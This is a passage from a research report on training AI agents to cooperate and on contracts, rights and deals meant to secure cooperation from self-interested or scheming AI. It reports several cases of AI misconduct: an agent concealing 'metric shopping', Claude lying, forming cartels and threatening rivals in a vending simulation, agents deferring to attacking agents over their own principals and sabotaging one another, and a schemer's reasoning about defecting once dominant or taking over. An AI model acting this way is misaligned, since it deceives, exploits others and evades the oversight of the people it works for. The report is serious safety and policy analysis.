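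An agent's behaviour may look cooperative even when its motives are not. In one of Anthropic's episodes, a Mythos 5 agent instructed to use the language Rust proposed settling the dispute by an objective comparison. The proposal looked fair, and the outcome counted as a truce. But in its private reasoning, the agent had noted that Rust would probably win and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Researchers knew the agent's goal because they had assigned it, but they learned of the tactic only because the agent had written it down. If the agent had learned to leave such thoughts out, they would have seen only a reasonable proposal.

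Testers can check how well their methods work by having one team train a model to pursue a secret goal and a second team try to discover the goal, without being told what it is, from the model's behaviour and reasoning. If the second team failed, then finding nothing in an ordinary model would offer little reassurance. Success would be more encouraging, though a planted goal might be easier to find than one that a capable agent had learned to protect.

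## Training agents to cooperate

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Researchers call agents independent learners when several learn at the same time, each from its own reward alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting on each other.

The payoffs show why. Let *p* be the probability that the agent cooperates and *q* the probability that its partner does. With Bill and Rose's payoffs, the agent gets on average

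1 − *p* + 2*q*.

Whatever the partner does, the agent gains by lowering *p*, its own probability of cooperating, so learning pushes *p* towards 0. The partner's learning does the same to *q*, the partner's probability of cooperating. Two agents that start out cooperating half the time get 1.5 each, but once both have learned to defect, they get 1 each. The agent would gain far more from a rise in *q* than from a fall in *p*, but an independent learner treats *q* as a fixed part of its environment.

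Repeating the game makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that agents will learn it. An agent gains by cooperating only if its partner responds to its moves, and two agents at the start of training act almost at random, without responding to each other. They usually learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied independent learners that had to navigate a grid as well as choose how to treat each other. In a game called Gathering, two agents collected apples for a point each. Either could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent for a while. Firing itself earned no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less when apples were plentiful.

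In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey and earned more if both were nearby when it was caught. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, which was hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. The networks were tiny by today's standards, but the result agrees with the human experiments, in which intelligence helped people do whatever the rules rewarded.

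Language models have already learned from human writing and been trained by developers to be helpful. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this keeps them from learning to defect. They further trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families as independent learners in three repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B, every model started above the payoff for mutual defection and then drifted down towards it.

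In another game, Trust-and-Split, two players privately receive rock, paper or scissors each round. The one with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both claim all ten, they get five each, worth 27.5 on average. If the coins always go to whoever values them more, each player averages 50. The trained agents told each other the truth about their hands, and then both claimed all the coins.

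### Counting the partner's payoff

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Suppose a developer adds to the agent's reward a share *w* of whatever its partner receives. The agent's rewards become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 + 2*w* | 3*w* |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 + *w* |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 2 + 2*w* > 3. Against a defector, it is better if 3*w* > 1 + *w*. Both conditions simplify to *w* > 1/2. Above that weight, cooperation is the dominant action, and an independent learner will learn to cooperate for the same reason it previously learned to defect. At a weight of 0.6, for example, cooperating beats defecting by 3.2 to 3 against a cooperator and by 1.8 to 1.6 against a defector.

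This is Hamilton's rule again, with the weight in place of relatedness. In a public goods game with *n* players and a multiplier of *m*, the same reasoning gives

*w* > (*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)).

With a multiplier of 1.5, the threshold is 1/2 for three players and about 0.66 for 100. The developer also needs to know the other players' payoffs in units comparable with the agent's own. This is easy for a company training copies of one model together, but much harder when the other players belong to a competitor.

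Piche and colleagues trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which gives the other player's reward a weight of 1. In Trust-and-Split, pairs of these agents averaged 49.9 out of a possible 50. But when they played against greedy agents, they got 17.5 and the greedy agents got 50.6.

This weakness follows from the method. An agent that values its partner's payoff as much as its own has no reason to stop cooperating with a partner that always defects, even though the agent's owner loses by it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) considered rewarding one of two agents with the sum of their payoffs. They found that this moved the equilibrium to one where that agent cooperated while its partner defected.

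### Learning that shapes the partner

A second family of methods keeps the agent's goal the same but corrects the assumption that *q* is fixed. Suppose that whenever the agent raises *p*, its partner learns to raise *q* by *s* times as much. Each extra unit of cooperation then lowers the agent's payoff by 1 directly and raises it by 2*s* through the partner's response, so even a selfish agent gains by cooperating if *s* is above 1/2. To benefit from this, the agent has to account for how its actions affect what its partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping.

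The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Before adjusting its own behaviour, a LOLA agent calculates how the adjustment would alter the partner's next round of learning. Two such agents learned tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that LOLA requires knowledge of how the partner learns, produces very noisy estimates, and looks only one update ahead. According to Piche and colleagues, the computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules LOLA out for large language models.

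Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a cheaper successor, Advantage Alignment. An advantage measures how much better things went after a move than they usually do. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the agent's own advantage. Leaving aside the discounting of older moves, Advantage Alignment reinforces it according to

own advantage + *β* × (sum of own earlier advantages) × (partner's advantage),

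where *β* sets the strength of the second term. In effect, the partner's payoff gets a weight that depends on how the game has been going. Take a move that loses the agent 1 and gains the partner 2, with *β* at 0.5. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the partner's gain has a weight of 1 and the move scores −1 + 2 = 1, so training encourages it. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1 and the move scores −3. The agent learns to be generous after good treatment and to retaliate after bad.

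The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, this way eight times from different random starting points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents usually cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a constant defector. Their average results in Trust-and-Split were less clean:

| Training | Payoff with its own kind | Payoff against greedy agents | What the greedy agents got |
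|---|---|---|---|
| **Own reward only** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Sum of rewards** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A harder test is to pair the agent with a partner that trains to exploit it. Piche and colleagues first had a learner practise against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. GPT-OSS-120B was set to low reasoning effort and did not learn during the practice. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to take more than its share, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which. When a learner practised against the Advantage Alignment agents, it found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate.

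These agents mostly hold up against unfamiliar partners, but two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. When the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. They also trained and tested each agent within a single game, so the results don't show whether an agent that learned to share coins would share in a different game.

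An agent can also shape a partner in order to exploit it. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired two copies of the small model Gemma-2-2b in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both learned independently, they ended in mutual defection and each got 1 per round. The researchers then made one copy a shaper. Its partner updated after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five such updates, so its reward reflected how it had influenced the partner's learning. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at the level needed to keep the partner cooperating, and finally let it fall further. By the end, the shaper got 3.96 per round and its partner got 0.10, less than it would have got from mutual defection.

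The researchers then changed the shaper's rewards so that it did best when both agents cooperated. The partner still faced the ordinary dilemma, but every run now ended in mutual cooperation. Shaping therefore advances whatever goal the shaper has, and an agent with private goals could use it to bring about cooperation or to exploit its partner.

### Practice with varied partners

Both kinds of shaping use special training rules. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to produce cooperation if the agents practise with a sufficiently varied set of partners. The agents were small neural networks that played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and could see all earlier rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple strategies, without being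 told which kind of partner it had. The simple strategies had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each possible outcome of the previous round.

These agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the simple strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, they went back to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues explain the result as a sequence of steps, each of which they tested separately.

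1. An agent that meets many unknown partners learns to work out during the game how its partner plays, and to adapt.
2. An adaptable agent is open to extortion. A partner can make cooperating slightly more profitable for it than defecting and keep most of the gain.
3. When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating. Further training strengthens this until both cooperate.

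This is encouraging for language models, which already adapt to what they read in a conversation, but the evidence comes from small networks in one game. Piche and colleagues found contrary evidence when they trained language models against their own earlier versions. Without the Advantage Alignment term, every run still ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of one model are probably a much narrower set of partners than random strategies, which may explain the difference.

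### Prompts and moral training

Anyone who uses a language model can ask it to cooperate. Piche and colleagues wrote prompts describing strategies like tit for tat, and an untrained model followed them well enough in the prisoner's dilemma. The same approach did not produce reliable cooperation in the two games where players divide goods. This may be because a defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a single unmistakable move, whereas a model dividing coins has to judge whether its partner's claim was fair.

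Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples or rewards, so it changes the model itself, while a prompt changes only the model's input. Researchers have fine-tuned models towards moral choices in games. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking examples, and it cooperated more even in a trust game outside the training set. Tewolde and colleagues object that prompting and fine-tuning both rely on users or developers who want a cooperative agent. An owner who prefers a greedy one can delete the prompt or train the model again.

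An agent's moral judgments may also be unstable in ways that a partner could exploit. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a test of four frontier models by Tennant and colleagues. Depending on the model, between 0 and 22 percent of moral judgments changed when the same considerations came in a different order. A model can therefore be consistent, at least on such a test, but a partner negotiating with one of the less consistent models could sometimes get a different verdict by rearranging its arguments.

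### Competitive pressure

Even if training works, a developer may have reason not to use it. Suppose two companies each decide whether to release an agent that always cooperates or one that always defects, and the agents then play the standard prisoner's dilemma on their owners' behalf. Each company gets 2 if both release cooperators and 1 if both release defectors. If they choose differently, the company with the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma themselves, and each does better by releasing a defector whatever the other does. An agent that reciprocates in repeated dealings loses less to defectors than one that always cooperates, so its owner has less reason to replace it with a defector.

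Developers can also weaken cooperation by accident when they train for something else. Anderson describes a case from Vending-Bench Arena, the multiplayer version of Andon Labs' simulated vending business. After Anthropic added training in running a business and resisting adversarial agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the simulation. Anthropic blamed the new training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8.

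Because Anthropic withdrew both kinds of training, the comparison doesn't show which one caused the problem. The change also didn't permanently solve it, since the later Opus 5 repeatedly broke agreements with its rivals in the vending test at the start of this report. But the case shows how hard it is to train for one trait at a time. The agents trained on summed rewards lacked resistance to exploitation, and a developer who tries to add it may get an agent that treats everyone as an opponent. Anderson adds that such an agent may hold on to its current goal more firmly and so become harder for people to correct.

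Using a second model to detect and penalise lies and cartels may not be enough. Anderson argues that as long as undetected bad behaviour still earns a high reward, training favours agents that hide it better.

### Cooperative behaviour and unchanged goals

Training rewards an agent for what it does. One agent might give its partner's payoff a weight of 0.6, while another cares only about its own payoff but expects its developers to retrain it if it defects. If both cooperate throughout training, they receive identical rewards, and training does not push the second towards the goals of the first. Adding the partner's payoff to the reward therefore does not guarantee that the agent will come to value it.

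Agents trained with shaping or with varied partners are still designed to maximize their own reward, and they learn to cooperate because their partners respond. In Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 44.9 against unconditional cooperators, who got 37.1, so they took somewhat more from partners who would not retaliate. Such an agent may be a good trading partner for an equal, but its training gives little reason to expect the same behaviour towards people who have lost the power to respond.

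### Training agents to work for other agents

Companies have a commercial reason to train agents for teamwork. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, cites a version of Anthropic's Claude that splits research tasks among several instances. It beat a single instance by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal test, though it used 3.75 times as much text. At that time, engineers mostly wrote each instance's instructions by hand. Epoch AI expected developers to replace those instructions with training, so that models would learn when to call on helpers and how to divide the work.

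Such training often gives the model the role of a subagent, which takes its task from another agent that directs the whole job. A good subagent does what the directing agent asks. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training played an important part in making its agents defer to other agents, including during the attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had learned to cooperate with whichever agents addressed them rather than with the people they worked for.

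It is still uncertain how much of the deference came from subagent training. Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission, and Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way but has no confirmation. Developers could change subagent training if it is the main cause, but deference would be harder to remove if agents pick it up from any training for difficult tasks. Making agents stick firmly to their own tasks would reduce deference but could also lead to conflict, since the Claude agents that sabotaged one another over a programming language were sticking to their own tasks.

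### Cooperative machines among people

An agent that cooperates might also lead the people around it to cooperate more. Hintze and Adami's *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024) studies this idea with simulated players, although a Michigan State University press release about the study, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, calls them "human players". Each of the 1,024 players was defined only by its probability of contributing to a public good. Over 10,000 generations, players with higher payoffs left more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes. They played in groups of five, and AI agents replaced some or all of a player's four neighbours.

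In the first version, the AI agents always contributed. This made no difference to how the players evolved. With a multiplier of 3, a player gets back 3/5 of each unit it contributes and so loses 0.4, whether its four neighbours all defect or all contribute. The players began to contribute only when the multiplier reached about 5, just as they did without any AI agents.

In the second version, each player also controlled how often the AI agents around it contributed. The agents paid for their own contributions, so the players evolved to keep their own money and make the agents contribute. The press release says this made the situation worse, but in the paper, the multiplier at which players began to contribute stayed the same.

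In the third version, the agents copied the player at the centre of the group. If *ρ* is the proportion of the *k* neighbours that are mimics, a player does better by contributing once the multiplier reaches

(*k* + 1) / (*ρk* + 1).

With four neighbours, the multiplier needed to make contributing worthwhile falls from 5 to 2.5 when a quarter of them are mimics and to 1.67 when half are. For example, if half are mimics and the multiplier is 3, a player that contributes 1 unit brings in two more contributions, and the three together return 1.8 units to the player. With two players and a multiplier of 4/3, which reproduces the standard payoffs, the partner must mimic at least half the time, the same threshold of 1/2 as for reward sharing and shaping. In each case, enough of the benefit of cooperating has to count towards the cooperator's own reward.

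Hintze and Adami acknowledge that they assumed perfect copying and that people don't simply evolve towards higher payoffs. A mimic must also know what the player will do in time to match it, which is difficult in a game with simultaneous moves. The simulation counts only the players' payoffs, not what a mimic's owner gains or loses, so it doesn't show that anyone would choose to run one.

Experiments with people partly support the idea that cooperation should be conditional. People often cooperate less with machines than with each other. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) had 1,152 participants play social dilemmas with language model agents, which they could talk to first. The agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from participants as other people did, even though these agents occasionally broke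 a promise to cooperate.

Control over an agent need not make people selfish either. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated their decisions to an artificial agent. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. These results don't contradict the simulation, because the simulated players kept their own decision and controlled agents that paid for themselves, while the participants handed over their own decision.

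## Setting rules and terms under which a self-interested agent cooperates

A company that deals with someone else's AI agent usually can't retrain it and may not know what goals its developers trained it to pursue. The company can still decide whether to deal with the agent again, what to tell others about it, and what contract to sign. A cooperation mechanism is an added rule or institution, such as repeated dealings, a reputation system or a contract, that makes cooperating the self-interested choice. It changes an agent's payoffs, not its goals, so it can work on agents with goals as different as those of a charitable fund and a paperclip maximiser.

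In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms: repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts. Under all of them, a player can still act as it would have without the mechanism, and nobody adds money from outside. A prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 is enough to show how each works.

### Repeated play

Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability *s*, and that both cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, a strategy called grim trigger. With the usual payoffs, a player who cooperates gets 2 each round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *s*). A player who defects gets 3 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + *s*/(1 − *s*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *s* gives 2 and 3 − 2*s*, so cooperating is at least as good when *s* is 1/2 or more. At 0.8, a player expects 10 from cooperating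 and 7 from defecting. At 0.25, a player expects 2.67 from cooperating and 3.33 from defecting, so the threat of retaliation is too weak to deter defection. The players in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments faced the same comparison with different payoffs.

Under grim trigger, one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If each player defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds, this will probably happen within 35 rounds. Tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, is milder. Against it, a player who defects once and then cooperates again gets 3 and then 0, instead of 2 and 2. The second round happens only with probability *s*, so the expected payoff is 3 for defecting and 2 + 2*s* for cooperating, and the threshold for *s* is again 1/2.

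The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested such strategies around 1980 by inviting game theorists to submit programs for a computer tournament. In each round, two programs earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Fourteen entries and a program that moved at random played matches of 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, was the shortest program and had the highest average score. Axelrod published the results before holding a second tournament, so entrants could prepare for tit for tat. It won again, in a field of 62 entries.

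Tit for tat can't outscore its partner in any match, because it defects only in reply. It won by cooperating with many partners and losing little to the rest. But its success depended on who else entered. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a program that defects early to see whether its partner retaliates. That program could do better than tit for tat in a population with many unconditional cooperators, but they expect it to do worse once selection has removed them.

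The threat of retaliation also fails if the players know which round is last. No one can retaliate after that round, so self-interested players defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when one side becomes dominant, the effect is the same as a last round, because the weaker side can no longer retaliate. Their example is the European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could not resist.

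An agent that expects to become dominant may defect before it does. Suppose that after each round there is a 90 percent chance that it will deal with people again, but a 50 percent chance that they will have lost the power to punish it by then. Once they have lost that power, its payoffs no longer depend on how it behaved earlier, so it can leave those rounds out of the calculation. The chance that it will deal with people who can still punish it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is below the threshold for cooperation, so the agent defects now, despite the 90 percent chance that it will deal with the same people again.

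### Reputation

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still punish defection if they can see one another's records. Under one rule, every agent starts in good standing and loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing. Agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the others. A defector then gains 1 once and loses 1 in each later round, as it would with a single partner that never cooperated with it again, so the threshold is still 1/2. Agents also need to know something about their partner's past partners, because otherwise they can't tell a betrayal from a justified punishment.

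This works only if an agent can't escape its record. An AI agent's operator could delete it and start a copy under a new name. If newcomers begin in good standing and a new name costs *k*, the agent can defect under a new name in every round and collect 3 − *k* each time. It gets 2 by cooperating, so a new name must cost at least 1 to deter it. A marketplace could demand a deposit from newcomers, or its members could distrust them until they had built up a record, but either measure would also burden honest newcomers.

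Copying also makes it unclear whose behavior a track record describes. If each copy has its own record, a partner who meets a new copy learns nothing from how the others behaved. If all the copies share one, a single defection harms them all, but this deters a copy only if it cares what happens to the rest. The record could be attached to the developer's name, which may last longer than any copy, but an update can change how a model behaves overnight while the name and the record stay the same.

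### Mediators and contracts

Mediators and contracts can work in a single round between strangers. A mediator is a third party that players can ask to choose for them, and its plan is public. It cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate. If only one does, it defects on that player's behalf. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Partner delegates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
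| **Agent delegates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too. A player can also cooperate without delegating, but then it gets 0 against a partner who has delegated or defected. Like the programs that cooperate only with an identical program, the mediator makes each player's cooperation conditional on the other's. But the players need to understand only the mediator, not each other, and they have to trust it to carry out its plan.

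A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator will pay that partner *x*:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | *x*, 3 − *x* |
| **Agent defects** | 3 − *x*, *x* | 1, 1 |

Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator *x*. Against a cooperator, the agent then gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *x* by defecting. Against a defector, it gets *x* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases if *x* is above 1, which makes it the dominant action. With a payment of 1.5, for example, a lone defector ends with 1.5 instead of 3. If both players cooperate, neither pays.

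The contract binds the players only if both accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work by Jackson and Wilkie, who showed that the prisoner's dilemma remains unsolved if players can only commit to payments on their own. The players must also have something to pay with that is worth about as much to the recipient as to the payer, and someone has to collect the payment. If a defector expects to pay only with probability *e*, the payment must be above 1/*e*, so a defector that escapes half the time must owe more than 2.

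Tewolde and colleagues prove that for any outcome every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, each of the four mechanisms has an equilibrium with the same payoffs. This holds provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and that players can see enough of each other's past. But universal defection usually remains an equilibrium too. A player gains nothing by being the only one willing to delegate or accept the contract.

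### Which rules language models can use

Tewolde and colleagues tested which equilibrium language models would reach by adding the mechanisms to the four dilemmas in which most of their six models had defected almost every time. These were the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the trust game, an investor has already put $1 into another player's business and can add $4. The business multiplies the total investment by four. The owner then decides whether to split the proceeds or keep them, without knowing whether the investor added the $4. If the investor adds the money and the owner splits, each gets $10. But the owner always does better by keeping everything, so the investor does better by not adding the $4, and each ends with $4.

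The researchers ran every combination of models three times, except in the reputation games, where partners changed at random after each round. The six models made over 50,000 decisions in all. Repeated games had an 80 percent chance of continuing, and players could see the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each model drafted a proposal and the players voted on which to use. They could then decline to delegate to the winning mediator or reject the winning contract.

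This table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four games | All four after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not tested |
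| **Reputation, with past partners' records** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not tested |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best overall. Repetition did nearly as well in the prisoner's dilemma and slightly better in the trust game, but recovered only about a third of the possible gain in the other two games. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of those two games. The public goods game also has three players, so a player who stops contributing to punish a free rider hurts the third player too.

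The models cooperated much less when partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an experiment on people, which suggested that they give more when the reward has to come from a third party than when the recipient can return the favour. Theory suggests that players should do better with information about a partner's past partners, but the models did worse with it. They also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. The models may have been bad at using the records. But if others behave like that, an agent gains nothing from a good record. Cooperation also rose when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the incentives imply.

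The last column of the table shows a simulation of what would happen if users kept switching to better-performing models. All six models began with equal shares, and those with higher average payoffs gained share over 1,000 steps. The models didn't learn during the simulation, so only their shares changed. Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models and nearly all the remaining cooperation. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that used the mechanism badly, and the survivors cooperated almost completely.

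Under suitable rules, an owner who cares only about results will choose an agent that cooperates, which partly answers the worry that competition will push developers to release defectors. The models' written reasoning fits this account. They did not need to care about their partners to cooperate, and they most often justified their decisions by their own payoff or by the equilibrium of the game.

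A mechanism must also be designed well. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the contracts the models drafted made full cooperation at least as good as any alternative for each player, whatever the others did. In the trust game, all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this in only half to two thirds of their drafts. One good proposal was often enough, because the other players could vote for it. At first, mediation did worse than contracts, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. These two models also had trouble with contracts in a stag hunt, a simpler game that the other mechanisms solved for them, so contracts may confuse weaker models.

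The experiment doesn't test enforcement, which is the hardest part of a contract. The researchers' software made every payment automatically, so no model could hide its assets, dispute the facts or refuse to pay. The results therefore show whether models recognise and use a good rule, but not whether anyone could enforce one against a powerful agent.

### Rights to trade

An AI system can't currently rely on a contract in this way, because the law doesn't treat it as a person who can own property or sue. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that this makes conflict more likely. They model humanity and an AI with different goals as two players, each of which can leave the other alone or attack by trying to disable it permanently. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only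 one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

These payoffs are 1,000 times those in Axelrod's tournaments. Attacking is the dominant action, so both players attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Unlike Axelrod's programs, the players can't expect a second round, because a successful attack leaves the victim unable to respond.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, which are basic private rights that corporations already have. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Salib says of an AI without such rights, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." With these rights, humans and AI systems could make many small trades. Neither side would have to trust the other with much at once, and an attack would end all future trade. Salib and Goldstein think a right not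 to be harmed would have little effect on its own.

Suppose trade earns each side 200 a year and has a 95 percent chance of continuing after each year. It lasts 20 years on average, so it is worth 4,000 and raises the value of mutual peace from 3,000 to 7,000. A surprise attack is worth only 5,000, so an agent that expects the other side to keep the peace does better by keeping it too. Trade would have to earn each side at least 100 a year to have this effect.

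An agent that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side does better by staying peaceful only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Let *c* be the probability that the other side stays peaceful. Staying peaceful has an expected payoff of 7,000*c*, and attacking has an expected payoff of 5,000*c* + 1,000(1 − *c*), so peace is better if *c* is above 1/3. More valuable trade would lower that threshold, but not to zero.

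The model assumes a moderately powerful AI that people could still fight and that could still gain from trading with them. If people had little left to sell, trade would be worth less than the 100 a year needed, and attacking would again be the AI's better choice. An AI could also use its property to buy computing power and become harder to resist.

Granting rights to an AI is also a promise, since a legislature can repeal them, and an AI that expects repeal has less reason to keep the peace. One reply is that many AI systems that own property would share an interest in preserving the courts that protect it. Each could one day be the weaker party, so it would not want to set a precedent for taking from the weak. But this arrangement protects people only if the AI systems include them in it.

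### Paying an AI for disclosure or help

People could also offer particular AI systems a deal without changing the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, proposes such deals with AI systems that hide goals of their own and act strategically to advance them. It focuses on "early" schemers, which have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system could still sabotage safety research or leave security holes for a later, more powerful AI to use.

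The developer would offer to pay the AI to stop. In return, the AI might demonstrate that it is misaligned, report weaknesses in the company's security, or reveal the signals that its copies use to recognise one another. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, because the AI can't sign a contract itself. The AI could spend the money on any harmless purpose, but the foundation would hold most of it until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

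An early schemer might accept a deal with people because its alternatives are poor. Its developers will soon replace it. It could help its successor seize power, but the successor may have different goals and no reason to reward it. It could secretly try to give the successor its own goals, but its developers failed to give it theirs even though they could work openly. People have an advantage over a future AI as partners because they already exist and can negotiate.

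Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, estimates how large such an offer might have to be in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025). Suppose people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources but have only a 50 percent chance of following through. The AI halves the value again because it can't be sure that its evidence is genuine. The offer is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent of all resources to an AI that values them in proportion to their amount. That is just enough to stop an AI with a 10 percent chance of taking over from trying, and Finnveden hesitates to recommend offering so much. An AI with a 1 percent chance would accept 5 percent on the same terms, since that would be worth 1.25 percent.

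People can offer less in a deal if the AI systems want different things. Suppose 20 systems each care only about their own power, and there is a 50 percent chance that one of them will take over. If all are equally likely to succeed, each has a 2.5 percent chance. With the same discount for distrust, an offer of 12 percent is worth 3 percent to any one of them, so accepting is better than trying to take over. People may need a deal with only one system, if its disclosure is enough to stop the others.

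An AI that is satisfied with very little should require even less in return for cooperating. A comment under the Alignment Forum version of *Making deals with early schemers* argues that failing to make credible offers to such systems would waste an enormous opportunity. Finnveden is less sure that promises would change much. He expects some people would reward an AI that wanted only a millionth of the universe's resources and had helped prevent a takeover, even without a promise. A promise could still matter if, for example, the AI's developer would otherwise have deleted the model or withheld the evidence of its help.

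Finnveden also considers how to set the payment. A company could negotiate in advance, or pay for a specified result, such as $1 billion for convincing evidence of misalignment. It could also promise to pay enough that no AI would regret having helped. Under that rule, an AI willing to destroy humanity would receive more than one with scruples about hurting people, because it would have given up more. This could reward an AI for making its own preferences more aggressive.

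His rough estimate is that an ambitious programme, with a company pledging 10 percent of its shares, would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about 0.14 percentage points. He starts with a 15 percent chance that the promises would change an AI's mind and halves it because other AI systems might have helped anyway. He then multiplies by a 17-point reduction in risk if an AI cooperates, by 20 percent for the chance that AI systems are hiding goals, and by 55 percent because people might discover the hidden goals in other ways. He warns against taking the numbers at face value. Most are guesses, and changing any one of them changes the result in proportion.

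According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried a small version of such a deal. They tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop lying to experimenters if it could object to tasks it disliked. In some cases, an objection could also lead to a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated the money.

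But offering money had no more effect than offering to pass Claude's objection on to Fish, who worked on the welfare of AI models. So the trial shows that an offer can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that payment does. The model may have valued being heard, or it may have responded to the invitation to object as it would to any polite request. The model is also old and had no realistic chance of seizing power, so its choice is weak evidence about the systems these proposals are meant for.

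### Whether the AI can believe the offer

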